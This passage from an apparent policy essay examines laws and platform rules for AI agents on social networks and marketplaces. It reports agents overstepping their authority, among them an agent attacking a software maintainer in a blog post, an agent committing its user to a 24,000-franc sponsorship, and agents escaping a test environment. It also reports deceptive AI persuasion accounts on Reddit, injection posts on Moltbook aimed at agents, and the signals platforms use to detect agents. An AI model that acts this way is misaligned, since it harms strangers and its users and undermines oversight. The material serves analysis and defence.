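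AB 853 will help people recognise a fake video that an agent posts, if the file still carries its provenance data. It does much less about an agent that argues with strangers in plain text, because ordinary written replies carry no such data for the platform to detect. A platform could comply fully and still not know which of its accounts are run by agents.

The federal proposal has a similar gap. Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and John Curtis announced the bill on June 25, 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) would cover social networks, search engines and similar services with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5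 billion in yearly revenue. They would have to clearly label AI-made images, video and audio that carry a machine-readable mark, and they could not remove the mark. For text, the bill would only create a working group to develop recommendations.

A separate clause on chatbots comes closer to covering agents. The bill's definition of a chatbot includes a system that publicly posts text through an API, which describes many autonomous accounts. But the duty to disclose falls on whoever makes the chatbot available to users, and the platform has no duty to check. Read literally, the bill also excludes agents that only write text, although the sponsors plainly meant to include them. A chatbot must be a "generative artificial intelligence system", which the bill defines as one that creates or modifies digital content, and it defines digital content as images, video or audio.

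### Speech, anonymity and wrongful removal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, led the opposition to SB 1001's original duties. In a letter to Hertzberg, EFF (2018) argued that bots often carry their makers' speech, including poetry, political comment and satire. Some art works only while the audience is unsure whether a person or a program is behind it, and a compulsory label would spoil it. American courts look closely at laws that compel speech, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak.

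Supporters of disclosure can answer the free-speech objection better now than in 2018, because an agent's operator, unlike the author of a scripted bot, may not know what the agent will post. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how platforms moderate content. She suggested that technology may weaken the link between what an AI system does and a human's right to free speech. The committee added that AB 410 would let a bot talk about anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules. It conceded that some people shape a model so carefully that its output is their own speech, and that courts would have to decide those cases individually.

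This answer supports a duty on operators better than a duty on platforms, because platforms have speech rights of their own. In the same Supreme Court case, the majority generally affirmed that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial decisions. Also in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked key parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. According to the Daily Journal, the court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, because the law compelled speech about content. A court might also have blocked the reports to the Attorney General in the first SB 1001. A bare count of suspected bots is arguably less about content than a report on how a company treats different kinds of speech, but a state would have to persuade a court of that.

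The objection about anonymity concerns enforcement more than the label itself. After Brown signed the law, EFF acknowledged that labelling an account as a bot does not reveal who runs it. Anonymity is at risk when a platform mistakenly labels or removes a human's account, then demands identity documents before reversing the decision. Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the Assembly committee in 2025 that whistleblowers depend on anonymity and may one day use bots to publish what they know. One of its members had built a bot that announced when surveillance equipment appeared on local councils' agendas.

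A law can meet part of this concern by requiring a label that doesn't name the operator. Similarly, the federal bill's machine-readable mark for content need not identify the user. But such a label doesn't help a victim who wants compensation from the operator, and unknown operators were one of the main reasons for turning to the platform. A rule could let the platform hold the name and release it only on a court's order. That would help victims, but operators would have to trust the platform with their identity, and a whistleblower might reasonably refuse.

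EFF's strongest objection was to the 72-hour rule. A platform that received a report would have had to guess whether the account was a bot from network addresses, mouse movements or the timing of keystrokes. Those clues can make people who use privacy tools, or disabled people who dictate their posts, look like bots. Many accounts also belong to what EFF calls "centaurs", a person and a machine working together. With so little time, and with the law satisfied by taking the account down, the platform would have had no reason to have a person check each decision. EFF also expected trolls to report their opponents as bots. It pointed out that people had already used platforms' reporting systems to silence Black Lives Matter activists and campaigners for democracy in Vietnam.

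The argument about incentives doesn't depend on exactly how often platforms make such mistakes. A law that punishes a platform for leaving a bot up, but never for removing a person, will push it towards removal. That is a reason to change the rule, but not necessarily to drop the duty. Platforms already remove accounts by mistake under their own terms, as the Reddit user who lost her Instagram account complained. A legislature that imposed the duty could also require notice, human review and a deadline for restoring accounts, as European law already does in part. SB 1001's first draft set a deadline for deciding whether to label or remove an account, but included no way for a person to challenge the decision.

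## The view that platforms owe users access for their agents

Supporters of this view think a platform's users have a right to send agents in their place. The investor Albert Wenger (2026), in *The Right to be Represented by an Agent*, recalls that many people dismissed the idea when he gave a talk on such a right more than ten years ago. Pattison and colleagues have now worked it out in much more detail. Of the six, Boulos works for the AI company Imbue and the others are academics.

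### Three principles

Delegation creates a strong presumption against blocking an authenticated agent that does only what its user may do. Pattison and colleagues argue that the agent needs no right of its own, because the user is exercising theirs through it. They compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that ignores the relative overrides the patient. They also compare it to a browser, since a platform shouldn't turn people away because of the browser they chose.

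Platforms can already forbid customers to lend their logins to friends. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents are different, because a friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent was never going to be a customer. The agent's developer might have been one, though, since it may want data about what the user reads and buys. The paper addresses this by borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An agent must be loyal and careful and stay within its instructions, so one that also collects training data for its developer has gone beyond what its user authorised.

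**Transparency** requires agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms to disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. If a platform slows an agent down without saying so, the agent's user may blame the agent and not think of changing platforms. On sites that people may read anonymously, an agent would only have to prove that somebody had authorised it, without naming them. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would similarly require AI web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). But agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so developers have little incentive to identify their agents honestly unless platforms need a reason to block them.

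**Proportional restriction** supplies that requirement. A platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, which it can show from actual incidents or from safety tests that reveal a believable way for harm to occur. The restriction must then pass three steps:

1. It must be well suited to reducing the risk.
2. No milder measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs must not outweigh its benefits.

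Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, safety, other people's privacy and unlawful conduct as grounds for a platform to restrict users' agents. They reject restrictions meant to lock in users' data or protect the platform's competitive position, and restrictions based on speculation about what might go wrong.

### Agents that serve their users

Users would need these principles less if platforms offered them good agents, but Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that such agents would mostly serve the platforms. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one party, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Platforms are go-betweens that profit from the people they bring together, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the agents that platforms control to work the same way. A platform's agent could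 use what it had learned about each user to steer them towards the company's own goods or an advertiser's. After a few years, switching would be hard because a new agent would have to learn about the user from scratch.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for "agent advocates", which would act only for their users and ideally run on the user's own device or a private cloud. An advocate could merge feeds from several social networks, or run a group chat among people who use different messaging apps. Because this would weaken platforms' power over users, the researchers expect platforms to try to block advocates. They want regulators to prevent such blocking and perhaps to require platforms to offer APIs for agents. They also call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platform companies don't own, and for credentials that trace each agent to someone accountable for it.

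It is less clear who would build the advocates. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company might start with a loyal agent and later find disloyalty more profitable, and note that OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call the other parties an agent may secretly serve, such as its developer or an advertiser, "shadow principals". They suggest that as fewer people look at websites, advertisers may pay AI developers instead. The Consumer Federation of America warns in *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

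A right of access could therefore move power from Amazon to OpenAI without giving much of it to the shopper. The shopper could at least choose between the two companies' agents, which is better than having only Amazon's. But that choice is worth much more if the law also requires the agent to be loyal to the shopper.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a law that combines access with loyalty. His office released a draft on June 29, 2026, explaining that "consumers deserve a real choice in the marketplace" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, traces the idea to older rules for telephone companies, such as the one that lets customers keep their number when they switch carriers.

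The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. These may be social networks, shops, or personal finance or AI services, so a popular chatbot might also have to admit other companies' agents. Each user could appoint a "custodial user agent" to manage their interactions, purchases, posts and settings "on the same terms as a user". The user must expressly authorise the agent and be able to withdraw its authority, which must have limits.

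The bill would require platforms to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection. It could limit requests and charge for use above the limit, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes this interface as a separate "door" and notes that the bill doesn't address agents that work in a user's own browser. Someone who uses Claude's extension in Chrome would gain no clear right to keep using it on a platform. A platform might find it easier to ban browser agents once it could direct them to the official interface.

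**The agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive.** It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause them foreseeable harm or go against their reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records of its actions, and never use the user's data for advertising. Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify that an agent meets all these duties. Developers can't produce reliable records of why an agent did something, and an honest mistake about what a user wanted may be hard to tell from favouritism.

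As written, the draft places these duties on the agent, which is software and can't pay a fine. It requires the agent's provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. One bad purchase may not amount to a pattern, although the provider could still lose its registration.

Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces American consumer protection law, before their agents used the interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft counts anyone who runs an agent for themselves as a provider, so an OpenClaw owner would have to register and would be responsible for ensuring that the agent was loyal to its owner. Goodman also questions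 whether the FTC is independent enough to run the register, since the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the President may fire its commissioners.

A platform could cut off an agent if its provider had not registered, if the customer had withdrawn consent, or if the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published privacy and security standards. The platform would then have to give the provider its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem, though it could keep the agent out in the meantime. The FTC could restore access on appeal if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence didn't support it.

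The bill doesn't settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake, or when an agent can bind its user to a contract. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. The loss could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider. The June draft creates a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but its task covers only harm to businesses and the government. A consumer with an unwanted hotel room would have to rely on existing law.

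Warner introduced the bill without cosponsors, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. It appears not to have moved since, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Large platforms would probably fight a new version. In June, industry groups opposed a related competition bill from Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar, as Roll Call reported in *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

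### Delegating a purchase

The view fits the shopping agent well. Its owner has an account and is allowed to buy shoes, the agent does nothing the owner couldn't do, and the marketplace still makes the sale.

eBay's ban on agents without its permission would probably fail the test of proportional restriction. It does prevent mistaken orders, so it passes the first step. But eBay could achieve most of that by requiring the shopper to confirm each order, while letting the agent search and fill the basket. Amazon's rule that agents must name themselves would pass, because transparency demands much the same thing. Its power to restrict any agent at its sole discretion would not. Whether the law already limits that power is a separate question, and one that Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity will help to answer.

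Scarce goods are a harder case. Suppose a marketplace has 500 pairs of a popular shoe and lets each customer buy one. An agent that buys a pair for its owner is within the owner's rights, but agents that check the page every second will take most of the stock before people shopping by hand can buy any. The marketplace could hold a draw instead of selling to whoever is fastest, which would treat everyone alike and restrict agents less than a ban.

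### Delegating speech

Pattison and colleagues don't limit delegation to buying. The text of Warner's draft expressly covers "user-generated content", which would include posts and replies, although Goodman reads the draft as dealing only with commerce. The operator of the account that joins strangers' conversations about personal finance is allowed to reply to them by hand. If operators can delegate whatever they may do themselves, X needs a good reason to stop the agent.

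People already delegate speech. Politicians use speechwriters, companies hire people to run their accounts, and someone who can't type may need an agent to post at all. If the user reads each reply before it goes out, the agent is little more than a writing tool, and the case for access is about as strong as it is for shopping agents.

The case for access is much weaker when the operator doesn't read the replies. A purchase mostly concerns the customer and the shop, but a reply takes up the time of a stranger who didn't agree to it and may think a person is interested in them. The transparency principle doesn't help that stranger much, because it requires the agent to identify itself to the platform, not to other users. Warner's draft has the same gap, because the agent's duties are to its user and none of them requires it to tell anyone else what it is.

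A platform can let people reply freely partly because a person gets tired after a few dozen replies. Pattison and colleagues want an agent to be "subject to limits that the user would also be constrained by". This could mean only the platform's written rules, in which case an agent could send thousands of replies a day wherever people have no cap. It could also include the practical limit on what one person can do. The second reading is more sensible, and it would justify rate limits for agents even on a platform that sets none for people.

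X's rule that AI bots may reply only to people who invited them would probably count as proportional. It targets replies that bother strangers and still lets an approved agent answer anyone who mentions it. X could defend that rule more easily than its threat to suspend people who script its website, because the threat also affects users who can't type.

But Warner's draft would make the invitation rule harder to keep. People may reply to strangers uninvited, and agents would have access on the same terms as people. X could limit usage, but the draft ties such limits to cost and risk to the platform, so annoyance to other users would count only if it also hurt X. Unwanted financial tips may not count as "malicious" either. A right to delegate buying therefore shouldn't extend automatically to unsolicited speech. A better bill would let platforms limit agents' contact with people who haven't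 asked for it. That bill would also be easier to defend in court, because ordering platforms to carry agents' posts invites a First Amendment challenge, which Goodman thinks a purely commercial law could mostly avoid.

Pattison and colleagues let platforms protect places meant for people, such as support groups, and they accept Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, but they treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification. Huffman, however, describes all of Reddit as a place for human conversation. If Reddit may claim the exception for its entire site, most social networks could do the same, and users would have little right left to send agents there. If each community must justify itself separately, a group for bereaved parents would need evidence before it could keep agents out, which seems harsh. It would be simpler to let communities decide for themselves and require evidence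 only for platform-wide rules.

### Property, security, advertising and server load

Platforms reply that they own their services and needn't open them to anyone. Pattison and colleagues admit that American competition law is largely on the platforms' side. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Pattison and colleagues want legislators to change this. They point out that the law has long protected ad blockers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, even though both come between a platform and its user. The comparison works for agents that only read, but it is weaker for agents that place orders or write to strangers, which screen readers don't do.

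Supporters of this view also argue that platforms that present themselves as neutral, partly to escape liability for what users do, can't then dictate how people reach the content. This argument is less convincing because Section 230 doesn't require platforms to be neutral. Goodman's telephone examples support the view better. In its 1968 Carterfone decision, the Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. That reasoning depends on the company's power over its customers, so it supports a duty on very large platforms, as in Warner's bill, but not on a hobby forum with 300 members.

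Pattison and colleagues answer the security objection by defending only authenticated agents that stay within their users' instructions. But authentication only establishes who sent an agent. A registered shopping agent can still be hijacked by hidden instructions in what it reads, just as an anonymous one can. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform. On the day Warner introduced his bill, OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No user had delegated anything to those agents, so the incident isn't evidence against delegation itself, but it shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents. Platforms need to be able to block an agent before any dispute over its access is resolved. Warner's draft allows this when an agent fails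 the platform's security standards.

The answer on advertising is weaker. Pattison and colleagues argue that people may lawfully block advertisements, so a platform can't ban agents merely because they don't look at them. But the freedom to block advertisements doesn't oblige a website to serve people who do, and some websites turn them away. Pattison and colleagues expect new income from licensing deals and from tiny payments that agents could make without bothering their users. They allow cost-based restrictions if advertising collapses before that income arrives, so their position is more moderate than it first appears.

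A marketplace can accept users' agents because it still earns its commission when they buy something. A free social network has more to lose, because a user whose agent reads the feed may not see the ads. The fairest solution may be to let the network charge for agents' access, but Warner's draft ties fees to the platform's cost of providing access, which apparently excludes lost advertising revenue.

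Server load is the easiest objection to answer. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If that were typical, and one user in twenty switched to an agent, total traffic would nearly double (from 100 to 95 + 5 × 20 = 195). That is a serious burden, but a rate limit or a fee would deal with it, so it doesn't justify a ban. Most of the AI traffic that sites complain about comes from programs collecting training data, which the delegation principle doesn't cover. Such a program could still pose as somebody's agent. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms block any visitor that doesn't properly identify itself and its user, but that works only if the identification is hard to fake.

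## How much harm have outside agents done on platforms?

Pattison and colleagues would require a platform to show a concrete risk before restricting its users' agents, while people who want platforms to police agents think the risk is already obvious. Evidence about how much harm agents have done is limited. One company has counted harmful posts on a network full of agents, and a few individual incidents are well documented. Beyond that, the public mostly has to rely on platforms' own reports, which rarely separate AI agents from ordinary scripts.

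### Harmful posts on Moltbook

The largest count of such harm comes from Moltbook, the network where agents write the posts. In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts that more than 39,500 accounts published from January 28 to February 13, 2026, and classed 18.28% of them as harmful.

A language model first labeled each post as benign or not, then sorted most of the non-benign posts into one of three categories. If a post fit more than one category, it went into the most serious.

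| Category | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Normal discussion | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Manipulative | Emotional pressure, false authority, appeals to fear, anti-human rhetoric, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of login keys, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, no category given | | 513 | 0.22% |

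Staff at 10a Labs checked about 400 posts by hand. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and they warn that this category may include too much. It contains 70% of the harmful posts, so overcounting there would raise the headline figure. An agent that rants against humans may only be playing a character its owner wrote. Toxic and malicious posts together come to about 5%.

The malicious category is more reliable, because a security expert reviewed the posts the model classified as malicious. One offered agents free access to Claude if they sent their traffic through a stranger's server, which could then have read all of it. Others gave agents a command that would run a stranger's code on the owner's computer, or urged them to install untrusted add-ons. The sorting is still loose, since the second-largest group of malicious posts consists of predictions that civilisation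 will collapse, all from two accounts.

These figures describe what an agent might read on Moltbook. 10a Labs did not check whether any agent obeyed a malicious post, or whether any owner lost money or data as a result.

Counting accounts also overstates how many people were responsible. On January 31, two accounts that one person probably controlled published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. Some of the posts imitated hidden system instructions and told agents to upvote and follow. If the model classed all 7,179 as harmful, those two accounts produced 17% of the harmful posts. Moltbook did not yet require agents to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, as it does now. 10a Labs says people can get around the CAPTCHA.

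Harm on Moltbook is a poor guide to harm on other platforms. Most readers there are agents, so instructions aimed at agents are worth posting, while most Reddit readers are people, who would ignore them. An account on Moltbook can also hardly trick anyone into thinking it is human, so the study does not measure that kind of deception, which is the harm that most worries supporters of disclosure. Many of the posters may not have been agents, since people can post through agent accounts, and 10a Labs cites one estimate that humans influence a majority of the active ones.

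### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts there to post AI-written arguments without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

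The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three treatments:

- **Generic:** the AI models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community:** a model that the researchers had trained on past delta-winning comments wrote the reply.

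For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher read and approved every comment before the account posted it, after a random delay that was typically about 15 minutes. Because the steps never varied and a person approved the result, these accounts were closer to old-fashioned bots than an OpenClaw agent is, although models wrote all the text.

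Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community ones 9%, compared with 2.7% for human replies. The profiling, which the moderators particularly objected to, seems to have added little, because the margins of error for the personalised and generic replies overlap almost completely.

The researchers based these rates on 478 of the 1,061 posts they had answered, leaving out posts that were later deleted. This would inflate the AI's success rate if people tend to delete a post when nobody has persuaded them, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the AI replies would still have succeeded about 7% of the time, more than twice the human rate. The human rate also includes careless replies, but the personalised AI replies did better than 98% of the users with a long record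 of winning deltas. These results don't show whether anyone stayed persuaded.

Some of the success may have come from lying. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released with Reddit's permission, out of 1,783 in the experiment according to The Decoder. In 42.9% of the released comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. One account said it had survived statutory rape at 15, another posed as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed did not study which comments won deltas, so it is unclear how much the lies helped.

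It is also unclear how well the accounts escaped notice. The researchers reported that no user suggested that AI had written the comments, but users may have kept their suspicions to themselves because the community's rules normally restrict accusations about fake accounts. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the notice in which the moderators had to lift that restriction. The moderators learned of the experiment only on March 17, 2025, when the researchers wrote to them, and they told the public on April 26.

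Reddit had noticed more than its users had. A spokesperson told Research Live, for its article *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. That is consistent with Jaidka and Ahmed's count of 34 accounts, of which the moderators listed only 13 as still active. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said that the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, since a platform can recognise a fake account without learning who runs it or which other accounts belong to the same operator. The experiment ran for four months despite the removals.

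After the moderators went public, Reddit banned all the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit also said it had improved its automated detection. Huffman later announced that outside services would check whether users were human, without giving Reddit their names, Social Media Today reported. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

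The deception is better documented than the damage it did. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the experiment had harmed the community itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), she asks whether people will still trust that they aren't debating bots, and whether the community can serve its purpose if they don't. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether people posted less, or awarded fewer deltas, after April 2025.

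### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. The code looked AI-generated and the account's profile suggested that an OpenClaw agent ran it, so Shambaugh rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison 2026).

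The anonymous operator of the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, came forward about a week later. Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported that somebody had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up.

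A file of instructions gave the agent its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being an asshole. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared, so the agent may have written that line itself.

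Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human author unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a short order from the operator, who could send messages throughout. The operator's story can't be verified without the agent's logs.

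The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh thinks he limited the damage by publishing his own version the same day. He had recognised the author as an agent, knew how such software worked, and had hours to spare. He expects that "the next thousand people won't be ready". That is plausible, but one case doesn't show how often agents do this.

### Digg's closure

Digg, a site that relies on users' votes to rank links, reopened to the public on January 14, 2026, according to TechSpot, and closed again two months later. Reuters reported on March 13 that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, had told users that an "unprecedented" number of AI agents and automated accounts had undermined its voting.

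According to Mezzell's letter, which 9to5Mac quotes, spammers targeted Digg because they had noticed that Google still gave weight to links there, so planting a link could raise a website in search results. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, as Chowdhry reported in *Digg*, but could not keep up.

This is the company's own explanation, and a company laying off staff has some reason to prefer a cause outside its control. The explanation doesn't include the share of votes that were fake or the share of banned accounts that used AI models. Spammers planted links long before AI agents existed, and a simple script can vote. Digg also had other problems. In its post on X about the layoffs, quoted by Daily Dot, the company blamed a failure to find "the right product-market fit" and didn't mention bots. Perez writes in *Digg relaunches as an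 AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* that the site had not set itself apart enough from Reddit.

Still, bots probably contributed. Reddit removes more bot accounts in an average day than Digg seems to have banned in two months, but Reddit has a large staff and many established communities. A new site has few real votes to outweigh the fake ones. The same amount of spam can do much more damage to a small platform, which is also less able to pay for protection.

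### Purchases nobody asked for

Shopping agents could do a different kind of harm, through wrong orders, fraud, or visits that advertisers pay for even though no person sees the ad. The disputed purchases that Nielsen describes are only a forecast. Agents had few chances to buy the wrong thing in 2025, because very little of the shopping activity that Human Security measured reached checkout. Amazon has presented evidence of harm in its lawsuit against Perplexity, but as the plaintiff it has an interest in the outcome.

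*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an expensive mistake that happened outside any marketplace. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

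A marketplace where agents identify themselves could measure mistakes of this sort by comparing returns and refunds on agents' orders with those on similar orders that people placed by hand. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, so it should already have some of the data.

### Who meant the harm, and who could have stopped it

Most of the deception and spam was deliberate, though AI made it easier or more convincing. The Zurich researchers designed their system to pass as human and approved every false claim it made. The Moltbook spammer wanted upvotes, and Digg's spammers wanted links. OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash* reports that X cut off API access for apps that rewarded AI-written spam.

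Heyneman, by contrast, plainly didn't want a sponsorship bill, and MJ Rathbun's operator probably didn't want an attack on Shambaugh. Both had given an agent a broad goal and let it choose the means. Yao argues that responsibility should depend on where the agent left the task its user had authorised. That point is easier to identify in Heyneman's case, where the request was for meetings, than in MJ Rathbun's, where the operator had told the agent to blog and answer critics as it liked. A rule against intentional deception, like California's bot law, would not cover either case.

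No developer seems to have wanted this harm, and not all of them were well placed to prevent it. The Zurich team falsely told its profiling model that the Reddit users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media, and the model's developer had no easy way to check. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. OpenClaw's makers had more influence, because they chose to let agents rewrite their own personality files.

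The university could have done more. Its ethics committee had advised the Zurich team to follow Reddit's rules in full, but the advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Reddit removed most of the accounts but still didn't discover the experiment. It would have done better to work out that they had a common operator. On Moltbook, a limit on posts per minute would have stopped most of the January 31 spam without anyone judging what the posts meant.

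GitHub had much less chance to prevent the attack on Shambaugh. The agent had offered an ordinary code change, and nothing in that request showed what it would write after a refusal. The operator could have prevented the attack by reviewing posts before they went up, and left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh wanted GitHub to keep the account as a public record of what had happened. He has called for rules that make agents traceable to their operators, and for platforms to enforce them. Such rules might not have prevented the post, but they would have given him somebody to contact during those six days.

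## Can a platform tell an agent from a person?

A platform can label, slow down or remove only the agents it recognises. A legal duty to monitor for undisclosed agents is therefore only about as effective as the platform's ability to detect them. Some agents identify themselves voluntarily, but an operator who wants to deceive people won't use one that does.

### What a platform can observe

Few people browse from a data centre, so a request from one probably comes from a program or from someone using a privacy service. If an agent uses its owner's home connection, the platform can't tell the two apart by network address.

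A browser also sends details that can help identify it. When it connects, it lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference, and with each request it sends headers, such as the User-Agent string. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, carried combinations of headers that no real browser would send. The encryption lists were less useful. Their order split the six agents in the study into two groups, but the researchers think the order depended on the computer each agent ran on, so the same agent might look different on another machine.

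A page can also run a script that reads the browser's screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) report in *FP-Agent* that ChatGPT's agent consistently showed 13 cores and a single font, Calibri. Few home computers are set up that way, so an agent running on its developer's servers can stand out. Agents running on the user's own computer mostly showed that computer's real traits.

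Typing, scrolling and mouse movement revealed more. People type unevenly and often press one key before releasing the last. In the same study, some agents pasted whole passages, others pressed keys a few milliseconds apart, and every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to whatever it clicked. A platform gets none of this data when an agent posts through an API.

The text of a post is weak evidence of whether an agent or a person posted it. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found OpenAI's detector of AI-written text unreliable on short posts and in languages other than English. That was an early tool, but a better one would still not show who was posting, because a person can paste in text that ChatGPT wrote.

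Platforms can also compare accounts with one another. Accounts that were opened on the same day, share an internet connection and vote for the same posts probably have one operator, even if each looks human by itself. Reddit needed this kind of evidence to link the Zurich accounts. Comparing accounts doesn't help when one person runs one agent on one account.

### A test on eight social networks in 2024

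In June and July 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues tried to run automated accounts on X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. A script logged in through an ordinary browser and published a post with text or images from OpenAI's models. The script fixed every step in advance, so these bots did not choose their own steps as agents would. The researchers eventually had a working account on each of the eight networks, and they found no action against the surviving accounts or their posts when they checked until July 31.

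Facebook and Instagram each suspended three bot accounts as fake before a fourth got through, so the paper's abstract is too harsh on Meta when it says that every platform failed to detect the bots. The researchers suspect that frequent logins led to the suspensions. Threads, which ties its accounts to Instagram, asked the fourth account for a phone number to prove it wasn't a bot. After that single request, the account ran automatically.

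Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they seem. On Reddit, the researchers posted in a private community they had created, so there was no violation for Reddit to catch. X and Mastodon missed violations, since X prohibited using scripts to operate its website and Mastodon required bots to declare themselves. But the researchers had opened every account by hand, the posts contained little more than the word "test", and for ethical and legal reasons the accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything. One harmless post gives a platform very little to notice, so the test doesn't show whether the platforms would have caught an account that answers two hundred strangers a day and leaves far more evidence.

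### Browsing agents in 2026

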